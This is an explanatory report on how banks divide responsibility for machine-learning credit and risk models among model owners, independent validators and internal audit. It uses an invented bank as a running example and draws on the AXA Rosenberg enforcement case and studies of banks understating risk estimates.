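# Independent review of machine-learning models in banks: how model owners and risk teams divide responsibility

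## Models, model risk and the three lines in a bank

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, which card payments to block and how much capital to hold against losses. Any model can be wrong, and the people who built it are poorly placed to notice. In large banks, therefore, a business unit builds and uses the model, a separate risk team tests it and can keep it from being used, and internal auditors check whether both did their jobs. US supervisors described this practice in detail in guidance issued in 2011, which they replaced in April 2026. By then many banks had added machine-learning models, which find their own patterns in data, to the simpler formulas that the 2011 guidance was mostly written for.

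### What counts as a model

Broadly, a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, which people or systems then use in decisions. Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Their joint definition of April 2026, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is narrower. It covers only "complex" methods that apply "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The 2011 definition did not require complexity and also covered methods based on mathematical theories, as the law firm Orrick pointed out in *Agencies Overhaul Model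 Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the 2026 guidance but included other machine-learning models.

Under the US definition, a monitoring system that learns from past cases which deposits look suspicious is a model, but one that flags every cash deposit above a fixed amount is not. Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), uses a broader definition. When firms asked it to narrow the definition in its *Guideline E-23*, OSFI replied that it had left the wording "intentionally broad". The old Canadian guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates; according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, the new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results". A bank operating in both countries may well need two model inventories, or one built to the broader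 definition.

The US agencies also changed their intended audience. They expect the 2026 text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The 2011 text had no asset threshold, but the FDIC added one of $1 billion when it adopted the guidance in 2017. Neither threshold is strict, and a smaller bank may still be in the intended audience if it runs many complex models or has moved well beyond ordinary community banking.

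The rest of this report uses an invented bank, Northmere, as its example. Northmere has a national charter, $60 billion in total assets and a $4 billion portfolio of personal loans with a default rate of 4%. It approves new applications with a gradient-boosted tree model, which consists of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, such as whether income is above $40,000 or whether any payment was late last year, and the answers lead to a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. The sum of the trees' numbers, converted to a probability, is the estimated chance of default. Northmere lends when that estimate is below a cut-off.

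### How a model does harm

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used.

Suppose Northmere's developers trained the model only on loans from years of low unemployment. The model then underestimates the risk of lending to applicants who would lose their jobs in a downturn, and the bank approves too many of them. If defaulting loans are of average size, $160 million of the portfolio defaults at a 4% default rate and $200 million at 5%. An error of one percentage point therefore costs the bank $40 million, less whatever it recovers from the borrowers.

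Now suppose the model accurately estimates default for the salaried customers whose records the developers used to train it. Two years later, the marketing department uses it to pre-approve loans for self-employed people introduced by a broker. The code hasn't changed, but the estimates are of little use for these borrowers. The US agencies point out that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high model risk if the bank misapplies it. Testing before launch cannot expose a misuse that starts two years later, which is one reason supervisors want someone in the business to answer for how a model is used as well as how it was built.

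The agencies ask banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because models may share data, assumptions or methods, so one error can affect several of them. If Northmere's loan model, credit-limit model and loss forecast all use the same income field, one corrupted feed damages all three at once.

Supervisors do not fully agree on whose harm counts as model risk. The US text of 2026 describes model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". OSFI's *Backgrounder* to the Canadian guideline refers to "adverse outcomes" from a model's design, development, implementation or use, and includes consumer protection among the things at stake. If Northmere's model mistakenly rejects a creditworthy applicant, the applicant is harmed, while the bank loses a small amount of interest. Under the American wording, the harm to the applicant counts only if it leads to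 a cost for the bank, for example through a lawsuit. Consumer-lending laws, which are separate from model risk guidance, protect the applicant in the United States.

### Machine learning in banks, and why it is harder to review

The most familiar use is in lending, where a credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the bank approves, refuses or sets a price accordingly. Fraud models score card payments and transfers within a fraction of a second, so that the bank can stop a suspicious one before the money leaves. Anti-money-laundering models pick out unusual patterns of transactions or rank alerts from simpler rules, and an analyst decides which to investigate and report to the authorities. US supervisors used to have separate texts for two of these uses. The OCC had examination guidance on credit scoring from 1997, and the agencies published a joint statement on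 anti-money-laundering systems in 2021. The OCC withdrew both in April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026), so any such system that meets the new definition now falls under the general guidance.

The three uses differ in how soon a bank learns that it was wrong. A cardholder usually disputes a fraudulent payment within weeks. The bank may take a year or more to discover that a loan is bad. With money laundering, the bank often never finds out, because it hears nothing back after filing its report. A reviewer of a fraud model can therefore soon compare estimates with results, while a reviewer of a money-laundering model has to rely on much weaker evidence.

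To see what machine learning adds to the difficulty, compare Northmere's trees with the method they replaced. Banks have long scored loans with logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where p is the chance of default, each x is a fact about the applicant and each b is a fixed weight. With 15 inputs there are 15 weights to look at. If the weight on income has the wrong sign, so that higher earners look riskier, the reviewer sees it on the page and asks why.

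A gradient-boosted tree model cannot be set out on such a page. Lenders often feed it hundreds of inputs, partly because the method copes well with inputs that may not be useful. Each input is another data feed that can break or change its meaning, and it can also stand in for a characteristic that the bank may not lawfully consider. In a plain regression, an extra $10,000 of income shifts the score by the same amount for everyone. In a tree model, the shift may depend on the age of the applicant's account, existing debt and recent applications, in combinations that the training procedure found and no person selected. With 200 inputs there are 19,900 possible pairs, before counting combinations of three or four. A model of 500 trees with up to 16 end points each can hold 8,000 numbers, none of which means much alone.

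Frequent retraining also complicates review. A bank might refit a regression every year or two, but banks retrain some machine-learning models, especially fraud models, monthly or more often because criminals adapt. The model in use in June therefore differs slightly from the one reviewers approved in January. Reviewers can either review every version, which few teams have the staff to do, or approve a retraining procedure along with limits on how far its results may move.

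The tree model may well predict default better than the regression did, but supervisors treat complexity as a source of risk in its own right. The US agencies list complexity, assumptions and data quality among the factors that raise a model's inherent risk, and OSFI links more diverse data and more complex techniques to heightened model risk.

### The three lines

Banks separate the people who build models from the people who check them, following a general scheme for controlling risk that the industry calls the three lines of defense. The first line is the business that takes the risk. The second is an independent risk function that challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which checks both.

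The three-lines scheme has a legal basis for large US national banks. After the 2008 crisis, the OCC began informally pressing big banks for stronger risk management. In 2014 it turned those demands into written guidelines, the "heightened standards", in Appendix D to Part 30 of its regulations. They use the terms front line units, independent risk management and internal audit, which the OCC noted in the Federal Register (2025) are commonly called the three lines of defense.

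According to the OCC's supporting statement for its proposal to amend the guidelines, front line units should assess the material risks of their own activities on an ongoing basis, set written limits, and follow independent risk management's policies. The chief executive and the board hold them accountable for this. Independent risk management designs the bank's overall risk framework and forms its own view of the risks. It should report significant disagreements with a front line unit to the chief executive and to the board or its risk committee, and disagreements with the chief executive to the board or that committee. Internal audit evaluates whether both groups' policies are adequate and followed, looks for the root cause of any material problem, and reports in writing to the board's audit committee.

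At Northmere, the head of personal lending is the model owner and sits in the first line with the data scientists who built the model. The validation team works in the risk department. Internal audit checks whether the validators did proper work and whether the lending business respected the limits they set, but does not test the model again. The US agencies describe audit's role in the same way in their 2026 model guidance. The right to bypass the chief executive is perhaps the most important of the duties in Appendix D, because powerful people tend to support a profitable model.

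Appendix D applies to banks with average total consolidated assets of $50 billion or more, and to some smaller ones that share a parent with a covered bank or that the OCC designates as highly complex or risky. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. It called the existing standards extremely prescriptive and argued that their burden may be justified only for the largest institutions. Comments closed on 2 March 2026, and *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described Appendix D as unamended on 2 September. Estimates of the effect differ, but in each of them most covered banks would drop out. The OCC's paperwork estimate is that eight banks would remain covered, and its figures for hours of work imply 27 before the change; a legal update on Mondaq gives a fall from 31 organizations to five. Northmere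 would no longer be covered and could then divide responsibility among the three lines differently, though a bank that already has a validation team and an audit plan has little reason to abolish them.

### The supervisory texts and their legal force

Five documents come up again and again in discussions of model review.

- SR 11-7, the US *Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it on 4 April 2011 (the OCC's copy is Bulletin 2011-12), and the FDIC adopted it in June 2017. It was non-binding guidance, and it is no longer in force.
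- SR 26-2, also OCC Bulletin 2026-13. All three agencies issued it on 17 April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that it replaces SR 11-7. The agencies expressly call it non-enforceable.
- SS1/23, from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority. The authority published it in May 2023 with effect from May 2024. It is a statement of supervisory expectations, not a set of rules, and it applies to banks with permission to use their own models for regulatory capital.
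- Guideline E-23, from Canada. OSFI dated the final version 11 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for banks, insurers and trust companies. It too states expectations.
- The European Central Bank's guide to internal models, which the bank last revised in July 2025. The guide is not law, but it explains how the bank applies EU capital rules that are, and banks need its approval for the models in question. A loan-approval model like Northmere's would come within it only if the bank also used the model to calculate capital.

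In April 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect. The Federal Reserve had never sent SR 11-7 to Congress, and it told the GAO that such letters are not binding. The GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) that the letter was a rule anyway, because it told banks what they "should" do in future, applied to every bank under the Federal Reserve's jurisdiction, and had a substantial impact on how they ran their business. The finding did not cancel the letter, but it gave Congress a way to vote it down, as Brannon and Carey (2024) explain of such opinions generally in *The Congressional Review Act*. Congress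 did not do so, and SR 11-7 stayed in place for another six and a half years.

The 2026 text reads as though its drafters had that history in mind. It mostly replaces the older document's "banks should" with "sound practice involves", and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore fault Northmere for running a dangerous model, but not simply for departing from the guidance.

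A joint OCC and FDIC rule that took effect a few months later, on 2 November 2026, clarified and raised the standard for calling a practice unsafe or unsound. The practice must be contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation", and it must have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Some courts had used a looser test since the 1960s, under which the "possible consequences" of a practice were enough. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) states that harm must now be likely, not merely possible. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention, the formal finding that obliges a bank to make a correction, on somewhat weaker grounds, either because they could reasonably expect harm or because the bank has actually violated banking law.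 For anything weaker, they may offer an observation, which the bank may decline to act on. According to the Federal Register (2026), opponents of the rule objected that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble, and the agencies answered that their supervisory experience did not support this.

That exchange is central to model review, which consists largely of policies, procedures and documents meant to catch a loss before it happens. If Northmere used its loan model without any validation, an OCC examiner would probably issue an observation about the missing report. To go further on grounds of financial harm, the examiner would have to argue that the bank could reasonably expect serious losses. Whether an extra $40 million of defaults is serious for a $60 billion bank is a matter of judgment, because the rule scales the test to the institution. Loan refusals that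 broke a banking law would be simpler to pursue, because violations don't have to be material.

The bank would still be unwise to ignore the observation. Crowell & Moring point out that examiners can count observations against a bank when they rate its management, and that the narrower definition does not protect individual directors and officers, to whom the older test still applies. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent companies of most large banks, did not join the rule. It has adopted similar standards, but through guidance that it could change more easily.

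## What the model owner answers for

The model owner is the person in the business accountable for a model's purpose, performance, documentation and proper use. At Northmere the owner is the head of personal lending, who may not know how to program. She decides that the bank needs an estimate of default risk, accepts the model her data scientists deliver, and has to explain the losses if the model is wrong.

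*Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), gives the fullest supervisory account of the model owner's role. It defines the owner as the individual accountable for a model's development, implementation and use. Developers design, test and document the model. Users rely on its outputs for business decisions. Validators give an unbiased opinion on whether the model suits a particular use, and should have no part in building it and no stake in its approval. Internal audit checks all of them. The owner may also be the developer or a user, but not the validator.

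The 2026 US guidance does not use the term "model owner". The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies say that sound governance includes specifying which individuals are responsible for key activities, from development through validation to monitoring. A US bank can therefore give the role another name or split it, as long as someone is responsible for each activity.

Under the PRA's definitions, the owner is accountable for how people use the model, but users are also accountable for keeping to its intended purpose and allowing for its known limitations. A sensible reading is that a loan officer who ignores a warning is responsible for that decision, while the owner is responsible for having passed the warning on and for noticing if officers routinely ignore it.

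### Duties over a model's life

The table below applies SS1/23 to a model like Northmere's. The PRA lets the bank decide some of these assignments, including who decides to retire a model and, in most cases, who is consulted. For those, the table follows from the owner's general accountability.

| Stage | Who does the work | Who is accountable | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Owner, often at a user's request | Owner | Users, developers |
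| Data | Developers | Developers for the work, owner for the model | Users, suppliers of the data |
| Design | Developers | Developers for the work, owner for the model | Users |
| Developer testing | Developers, often with users | Developers for the work, owner for the model | Owner, on how much error the business can bear |
| Documentation | Developers | Developers for the work, owner for the model | Validators, on what they need to see |
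| Entry in the inventory | Owner's staff | Owner | Model risk team, on the tier |
| Use | Users | Users for each decision, owner for use overall | Validators, before any new use |
| Monitoring | Owner, users or developers | Owner | Validators |
| Repair | Developers | Owner | Validators, owners of linked models |
| Retirement | Developers and IT staff | Owner | Users, owners of linked models |

The second line validates a model before its first use. The owner cannot do the validation herself, but she is accountable for ensuring that it happens and that its depth matches the model's tier.

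Where the table names two accountable parties, developers answer for how well they build the model and the owner answers for the result. If Northmere's developers clearly recorded that they had trained the model only on salaried customers, they may have met all the bank's standards, but the owner still answers for the model's later use on self-employed customers. The PRA expects firms to assess the effect of unrepresentative data, make owners and users aware of the limitation, and take it into account when they set the model's tier.

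Developers should test the model on past data from a range of economic conditions and on plausible future scenarios, and compare it with challenger models where practical. This work establishes the conditions under which the model should perform acceptably, which the owner needs to know before letting anyone use it. Developers also outline the tests that the bank will later use for monitoring. They should document all this in enough detail for an outside expert to understand the model and reproduce its results.

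Responsibility for monitoring is less clear. In one passage the PRA says owners, users or developers may do it. In another it says that users, owners and validators share responsibility for it, while the owner remains responsible for the model's performance. Shared duties are easy to neglect, so it helps if a bank names one person to produce the monitoring report each month and another who must act on it.

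A retired model stays in the inventory. The reasons for retiring it may help the next developers, and the old model can serve as a challenger to its replacement.

### Why approval does not move responsibility

When validators support a model's approval, they give an opinion on whether it is fit for a stated use, based on the evidence they had at the time. The PRA says that owners, developers and users remain responsible for individual models even though a senior manager answers for the whole system of control. The US agencies say that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

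There are practical reasons for this. The owner controls many things that validators do not, such as which customers the bank scores and where it sets the cut-off. Suppose the bank approves Northmere's model in January, and in September a credit bureau starts sending a blank instead of a zero for applicants who have never missed a payment. The model treats the blank as missing information and scores these applicants as risky. Loan officers would probably notice the extra refusals within days, but the validators might not look at the model again until its next scheduled review.

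Moving responsibility to the validators would also damage the review. They are supposed to have no stake in the outcome, and they would acquire one if they had to answer for every later loss. They would be tempted to reject anything unfamiliar and, once they had approved a model, to defend it. (Validators who help to repair a model risk something similar.)

A business that believes approval transfers responsibility for a model to the validators tends to treat the review as an exam. Developers answer the validators' questions and volunteer nothing else. After the model passes, nobody in the business feels obliged to monitor it. When losses come, the business defends itself by pointing to the approval, and the validators say they weren't given all the relevant information.

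### The duty to disclose errors

SS1/23 makes the model owner accountable for giving validators all the information they need and for keeping the model's inventory entry accurate and up to date. An owner who finds an error and doesn't report it fails in both duties, and even capable validators may then spend months looking for a problem their colleagues already know about.

This happened at AXA Rosenberg, a US-based investment manager. Like a bank, it had people who built a model and others who tried to check it. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the facts in two orders in 2011.

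The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes an investment model that chose shares for clients largely without human involvement. One component rated companies, another estimated risks, and an optimizer weighed the two to recommend a portfolio. In April 2007 AXA Rosenberg's research company launched a new version of the risk component, and two programmers wrote the code linking it to the optimizer. Some risk figures were decimals and others were percentages, but the code failed to convert them to the same scale, so one 5% risk might count as 0.05 and another as 5. As a result, the optimizer largely ignored risks that many shares have in common, such as belonging to the same industry. Nobody independent had checked the programmers' work for the error, and simulations before the launch did not reveal it.

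An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the model with its planned successor, and urged an immediate fix. The decision fell to Barr Rosenberg, who had written the original model, chaired the group and owned or controlled 21% of it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) records that he told those who knew about the error to keep quiet and to wait to correct it until the new version was ready. The employee asked whether to inform the group's chief investment officer, and Rosenberg said no.

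That officer already had a team in London testing the model, because clients had complained that their portfolios were too exposed to particular industries. The team discussed its research with the employee who had found the error. By August it was close to finding the error itself, and in early September some of the research staff admitted that the error existed. On 24 September an investment committee approved the correction, although some members did not know that the change corrected an error. In early October a director asked about the model's poor results, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned of the error in late November. The firm told SEC examiners on 31 March 2010, the day they arrived for an inspection, and told clients on 15 April.

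The error cost clients an estimated $216.8 million across 608 of the group's 1,421 portfolios. The firms agreed to repay all of it and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a bar from the securities industry. None of them admitted or denied the findings. The SEC (2012) later noted that these were the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

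Concealment caused only part of that loss. The error had run undetected for 26 months before the employee found it, and an independent check of the code might have caught it at the start. Concealment then kept it in place for about three more months in US portfolios and four or more in the others. The SEC did not divide the loss between the two periods. The London team's experience is better evidence for a duty to disclose. Although the team reported outside the research company and had clients' complaints to guide it, it spent more than two months after the discovery searching for an error that people it was talking to already knew about.

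The group's escalation policy already required staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any breakdown in internal controls that cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000. The actual loss was more than $200 million, but the staff who knew obeyed the chairman instead of following the policy. The settlement required the head of the research company to report to the chief executive and gave employees an anonymous channel to a compliance committee.

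At Northmere, a data scientist who finds an error should tell the head of personal lending. The head should then tell the validators, the users and the owners of any linked models. She should also have someone estimate how many loans the error affected, which the SEC faulted Rosenberg for not doing. She may also need to restrict the model before a repair is ready. If she refuses to do any of this, the data scientist needs a way to reach the validators without her consent.

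### Control teams in the first line

Some banks place a control team, sometimes called "line 1.5", within the business, between the developers and the validators. The team typically checks documents before they go to validation, repeats the most important tests, keeps inventory entries current and follows up on overdue fixes. This gives a busy owner some staff who understand models and spares the validators half-finished submissions.

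SS1/23 has no separate category for such control teams. They could monitor a model on the owner's behalf but not validate it, because the PRA expects the validation function to operate independently of model owners. A control team works for an executive whose targets may depend on the model. A similar team inside AXA Rosenberg's research company would have received the same instruction to keep quiet.

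A control team can also weaken the checks made by the owner and the validators. Northmere's validators might skip a test of the data because the control team has done one, while the control team does only a quick test because it expects the validators to be thorough. The owner may come to think of her duties as the control team's. A bank can reduce these risks by stating in its policy that the team acts for the owner, and by having validators treat the team's results as they would evidence from the developers.

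### Shared, linked and repurposed models

Suppose Northmere's central data-science team builds a model that estimates applicants' incomes, and the personal loan, credit card and mortgage businesses all use it. If the head of the central team owns the model, he can fix the code but probably can't order the mortgage business to stop using the model. If each business has its own model owner, three people may demand conflicting changes to the same code.

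SS1/23 covers a similar situation, in which a subsidiary uses a model built by its parent group. The subsidiary may rely on the group's validation if the group's standards meet the PRA's expectations and the data and assumptions suit the subsidiary's use. The validation must also be rigorous enough for the model's importance to the subsidiary, which may differ from its importance to the group. The same reasoning suggests that Northmere should name one owner for the shared model, with the authority to withdraw it from all three businesses, and hold each business accountable for its own use. The inventory should list the three uses separately, because an income estimate that is $5,000 too high hardly matters for a $1,000 card limit but could matter a good deal for a mortgage.

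Owners of linked models can also adjust for the same risk twice. Northmere's loan model supplies default estimates to its loss forecast, which a finance executive owns. The head of personal lending, worried about a downturn, raises every estimate by 10%. The finance executive doesn't know this and adds 10% to the forecast for the same reason. Either adjustment is defensible alone, but together they turn $160 million of expected defaults into a forecast of $193.6 million instead of $176 million. The PRA expects banks to assess how such an adjustment affects related models and to tell those models' owners and users about it. If the adjustment is material, validators should examine it for both models. Banks can't do this without a firm-wide inventory that shows which models feed which.

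The third case is a model that the bank approved for marketing but now uses to set credit limits. The model estimates who will respond to a card offer. A wrong estimate wastes the price of a letter, so the bank put the model in a low tier and reviewed it lightly. Then the card business, short of time, began giving higher limits to customers with higher scores. People who urgently need money may be among the most likely to respond, so the bank could be giving its largest limits to some of its riskiest customers.

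The card manager is responsible for using the model outside its purpose. The marketing executive who owns the model also bears some responsibility, because the PRA expects banks to compare intended with actual use in the model inventory and to monitor for use beyond the original purpose. Neither can make the new use acceptable by agreeing to it. The US agencies describe analyzing the new use and its limitations, and reviewing existing controls, as sound practice. In effect, the bank should treat the credit-limit model as a new model, assign it a higher tier, and make the head of cards its owner.

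### The senior manager above the owners

UK regulators approve the holders of certain senior posts in banks, known as senior management functions, and each holder has a written statement of responsibilities. The PRA expects a bank within the scope of SS1/23 to give at least one holder overall responsibility for model risk management, and to choose the most senior person responsible for the risks its models create. The duties may include setting policies, assigning roles, making sure models are independently validated, providing enough staff and systems, and acting promptly when total model risk exceeds what the board has accepted.

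Firms that commented on the draft expected the chief risk officer to be the usual choice for the role, and objected that the PRA seemed to be mixing first-line and second-line duties in one job. The PRA's response, *PS6/23* (2023), explains that the role adds to other managers' duties and does not replace them. A bank may appoint more than one person, and the holder may delegate tasks but stays accountable for the framework. If Northmere were a British bank within scope and its loan model failed, the chief risk officer would have to show that the bank had sound policies, competent validators and a record of acting on their findings. The head of personal lending would still answer for the model itself. The April 2026 amendments to SS1/23 did not change this arrangement, as the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) shows. The US guidance has no equivalent post.

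Personal accountability may matter more as banks automate decisions. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, put overall accountability ahead of keeping a person involved in the AI's decisions. It is less clear what a senior manager must do to meet that standard. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice with AI, but Rundle (2026), a lawyer at the firm BCLP, complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that they did little to clarify what regulators expect. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) sets out proposals under which far fewer roles in the senior managers regime would face enhanced checks.

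## Independence: what it means and whether it needs a separate department

Supervisors want someone independent to review a model. A reviewer can be independent in at least four ways, and banks often provide one and assume that the others come with it. The reviewer may report to a different boss from the model owner, have pay and promotion that don't depend on whether the model passes, have access to the data and code without relying on the developers to send them, or have had no part in building the model.

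### Four kinds of independence

The reporting line is the easiest part of independence to check because it appears on an organization chart. Northmere's developers report to the head of personal lending and its validators report to the chief risk officer, so the head of personal lending can't order a validator to change a report.

The way a bank pays its validators can undo much of their independence. Suppose they get a bonus for finishing each review within six weeks. The quickest review is one that finds nothing, since every serious finding leads to meetings and further tests. The Federal Reserve and the OCC suggested in their 2011 guidance that banks tie validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their work and to how critical and unbiased it was. Judging quality is harder than counting finished reports, because a mistake that a validator missed may not show up for years.

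The London team at AXA Rosenberg had a separate reporting line but lacked access to information because people who knew about the error kept quiet. At Northmere, validators who receive only a prepared test sample can confirm the developers' arithmetic, but they will not learn that the developers left self-employed customers out of the sample.

Past involvement is harder to avoid because it tends to result from good validation work. Suppose a Northmere validator finds that the model predicts a 4% default rate for applicants with short credit histories, but 7% default. She recommends adding rent payments as an input and helps the developers choose a supplier. A year later, she reviews the revised model. She still has the same boss, the same salary and full access to the data, but if the rent records are patchy, she has to report that her own idea failed.

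She could have described the defect and the result a repair must achieve, such as predictions within half a percentage point of actual defaults for this group, and left the method to the developers. Alternatively, if the team is large enough, a colleague could review the repair. Forbidding reviewers to suggest fixes would be wasteful, since the person who found a fault often has the best idea of how to fix it.

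| Reviewer of Northmere's loan model | Reports outside lending | Gains nothing from approval | Gets data and code directly | Had no part in building it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator with a bonus for fast reviews | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Validator who sees only the developers' test sample | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Validator who designed last year's repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consultant hired by the head of lending, hoping for more work | No | No | Yes | Yes |

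### The argument for a separate department

The argument for putting validators in a department of their own has four steps:

1. Owners gain when a model shows low risk or wins approval.
2. That interest distorts models, or what people report about them.
3. A reviewer who shares the interest will miss the distortion or excuse it.
4. A separate department removes the interest.

Model owners can gain from lower risk estimates. If Northmere's model gives lower estimates, more applicants fall below the cut-off and the lending business grows. The head of personal lending still has a reason to want an accurate model, because she also suffers if those loans go bad. But the new business counts toward this year's targets, and the defaults may take a year or more to appear.

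For models that set a bank's capital, a formula determines how much the bank gains from a lower risk estimate. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks could use their own estimates of default to calculate how much capital to hold. A typical unsecured company loan needed capital of 5.19% of its value at an estimated default rate of 0.38%, and 5.85% at a rate of 0.49%. On €1 billion of such loans, the lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed by €6.6 million.

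The claim that reviewers excuse errors that benefit them rests mostly on supervisors' experience. The Federal Reserve and the OCC observed in 2011 that people who use a model challenge the parts that affect their own results or pay, are less likely to question an outcome that favors them, and may think a model is safe simply because business is going well. For example, a lending manager will complain about a model that refuses good customers, but may not mention that a model accepts too many bad ones until the losses arrive. The supervisors were writing about users, but a reviewer with the same targets would probably behave similarly.

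### Evidence that interest distorts risk estimates

Economists have tested the claim about distortion using banks' own risk models. The main studies all concern models that determine capital, where the benefit of a low estimate is easy to calculate, and none of them is about machine learning.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used Germany's gradual introduction of Basel II, which began in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to base capital on their own estimates. Those banks switched one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years a bank's estimates set its capital for some loans but not for others.

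The paper then compared estimates for companies that had loans of both kinds in the same year. Each bank was estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so the numbers should have been about equal. Estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

The banks seem to have known that their estimates were too low. They charged higher interest on the loans to which they assigned lower risk, and they understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for the unsecured part of these portfolios by €34.7 billion, or about 76%.

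The study does not accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing borrowers did not drop when a portfolio switched, and the bias was worse in loans made after the reform, possibly because staff left unfavorable impressions of a company out of its rating, which involves no change to the approved model. The study covers German company loans of at least €1.5 million up to 2012, a period that includes a severe recession. It infers interest rates for a small part of the sample. Banks also switched their best-documented portfolios first, although comparing loans to the same company removes much of that problem.

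Trading models give a quicker test, because the results arrive the next day. Banks estimate their value at risk, the loss they should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. With an accurate model, a bank should exceed that loss, which is called a breach, about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) reports an average of 0.54 breaches per quarter at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, over 497 bank-quarters between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Extra risk-taking alone would not produce that increase, because a bank that reported the extra risk accurately would have a higher value at risk and no more breaches than before.

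Weak banks' models may have failed because of the financial crisis, since breaches averaged 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009. Begley and colleagues used a regulatory threshold to separate this explanation from the effect of incentives. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, while one with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A fifth breach may also be a sign of a worse model, though the link between capital and breaches remained after controlling for earlier breaches. The study covered only 16 banks and most of the breaches occurred in one crisis, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

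Several banks often share one large loan, and US supervisors collect each bank's estimate of the same borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates on 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates. Across a portfolio, the estimates of a bank with little capital and one with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

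A bank that is willing to take risks might hold little capital and be optimistic about its borrowers, without intending to mislead anyone. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time, and the pattern remained. They also found that the estimates of banks with little capital were worse at explaining the interest rates on loans, as if the banks had set those rates using information that they left out of the estimates. Both results also appear in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018). However, they measured bias against the median estimate of the other lenders, not against later defaults, so their data show that banks' estimates differ in a direction that suits them but do not establish that those estimates are wrong.

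Other work suggests caution about how common the bias is. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found wide differences among nine large US banks, but only a few banks were consistently higher or lower than the rest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute disagreement partly to different credit models and unequal access to private information. A validator therefore can't assume from a low estimate that somebody wanted it low.

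*Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, found that banks with little equity tend to choose less conservative methods for estimating trading risk. Regulators let banks decide, for example, how to simulate losses and how many years of data to use. Each choice may be defensible alone, so a reviewer may find nothing improper. She has to ask why all the choices are less conservative, which is difficult if she reviews them one at a time.

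### Whether a separate department removes the interest

The German evidence supports the claim that interest distorts estimates, but it casts doubt on the claim that separation prevents this. The models produced low estimates even though supervisors had approved them and banks had to validate them every year. Behn and colleagues describe the risk management team as responsible for constant validation and recalibration.

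One explanation is that lower capital requirements benefit the whole bank, including its risk department, whose bonuses and jobs also depend on the bank's results. Moving a validator from lending to risk does not remove this shared interest, so the check on it has to come mainly from outside, from supervisors or auditors.

Northmere uses its loan model's estimates to decide who gets a loan. Low estimates benefit the head of personal lending, who has volume targets. The chief risk officer has no such targets. A separate department should therefore help more at Northmere than the capital studies might suggest, although none of them measured this kind of conflict.

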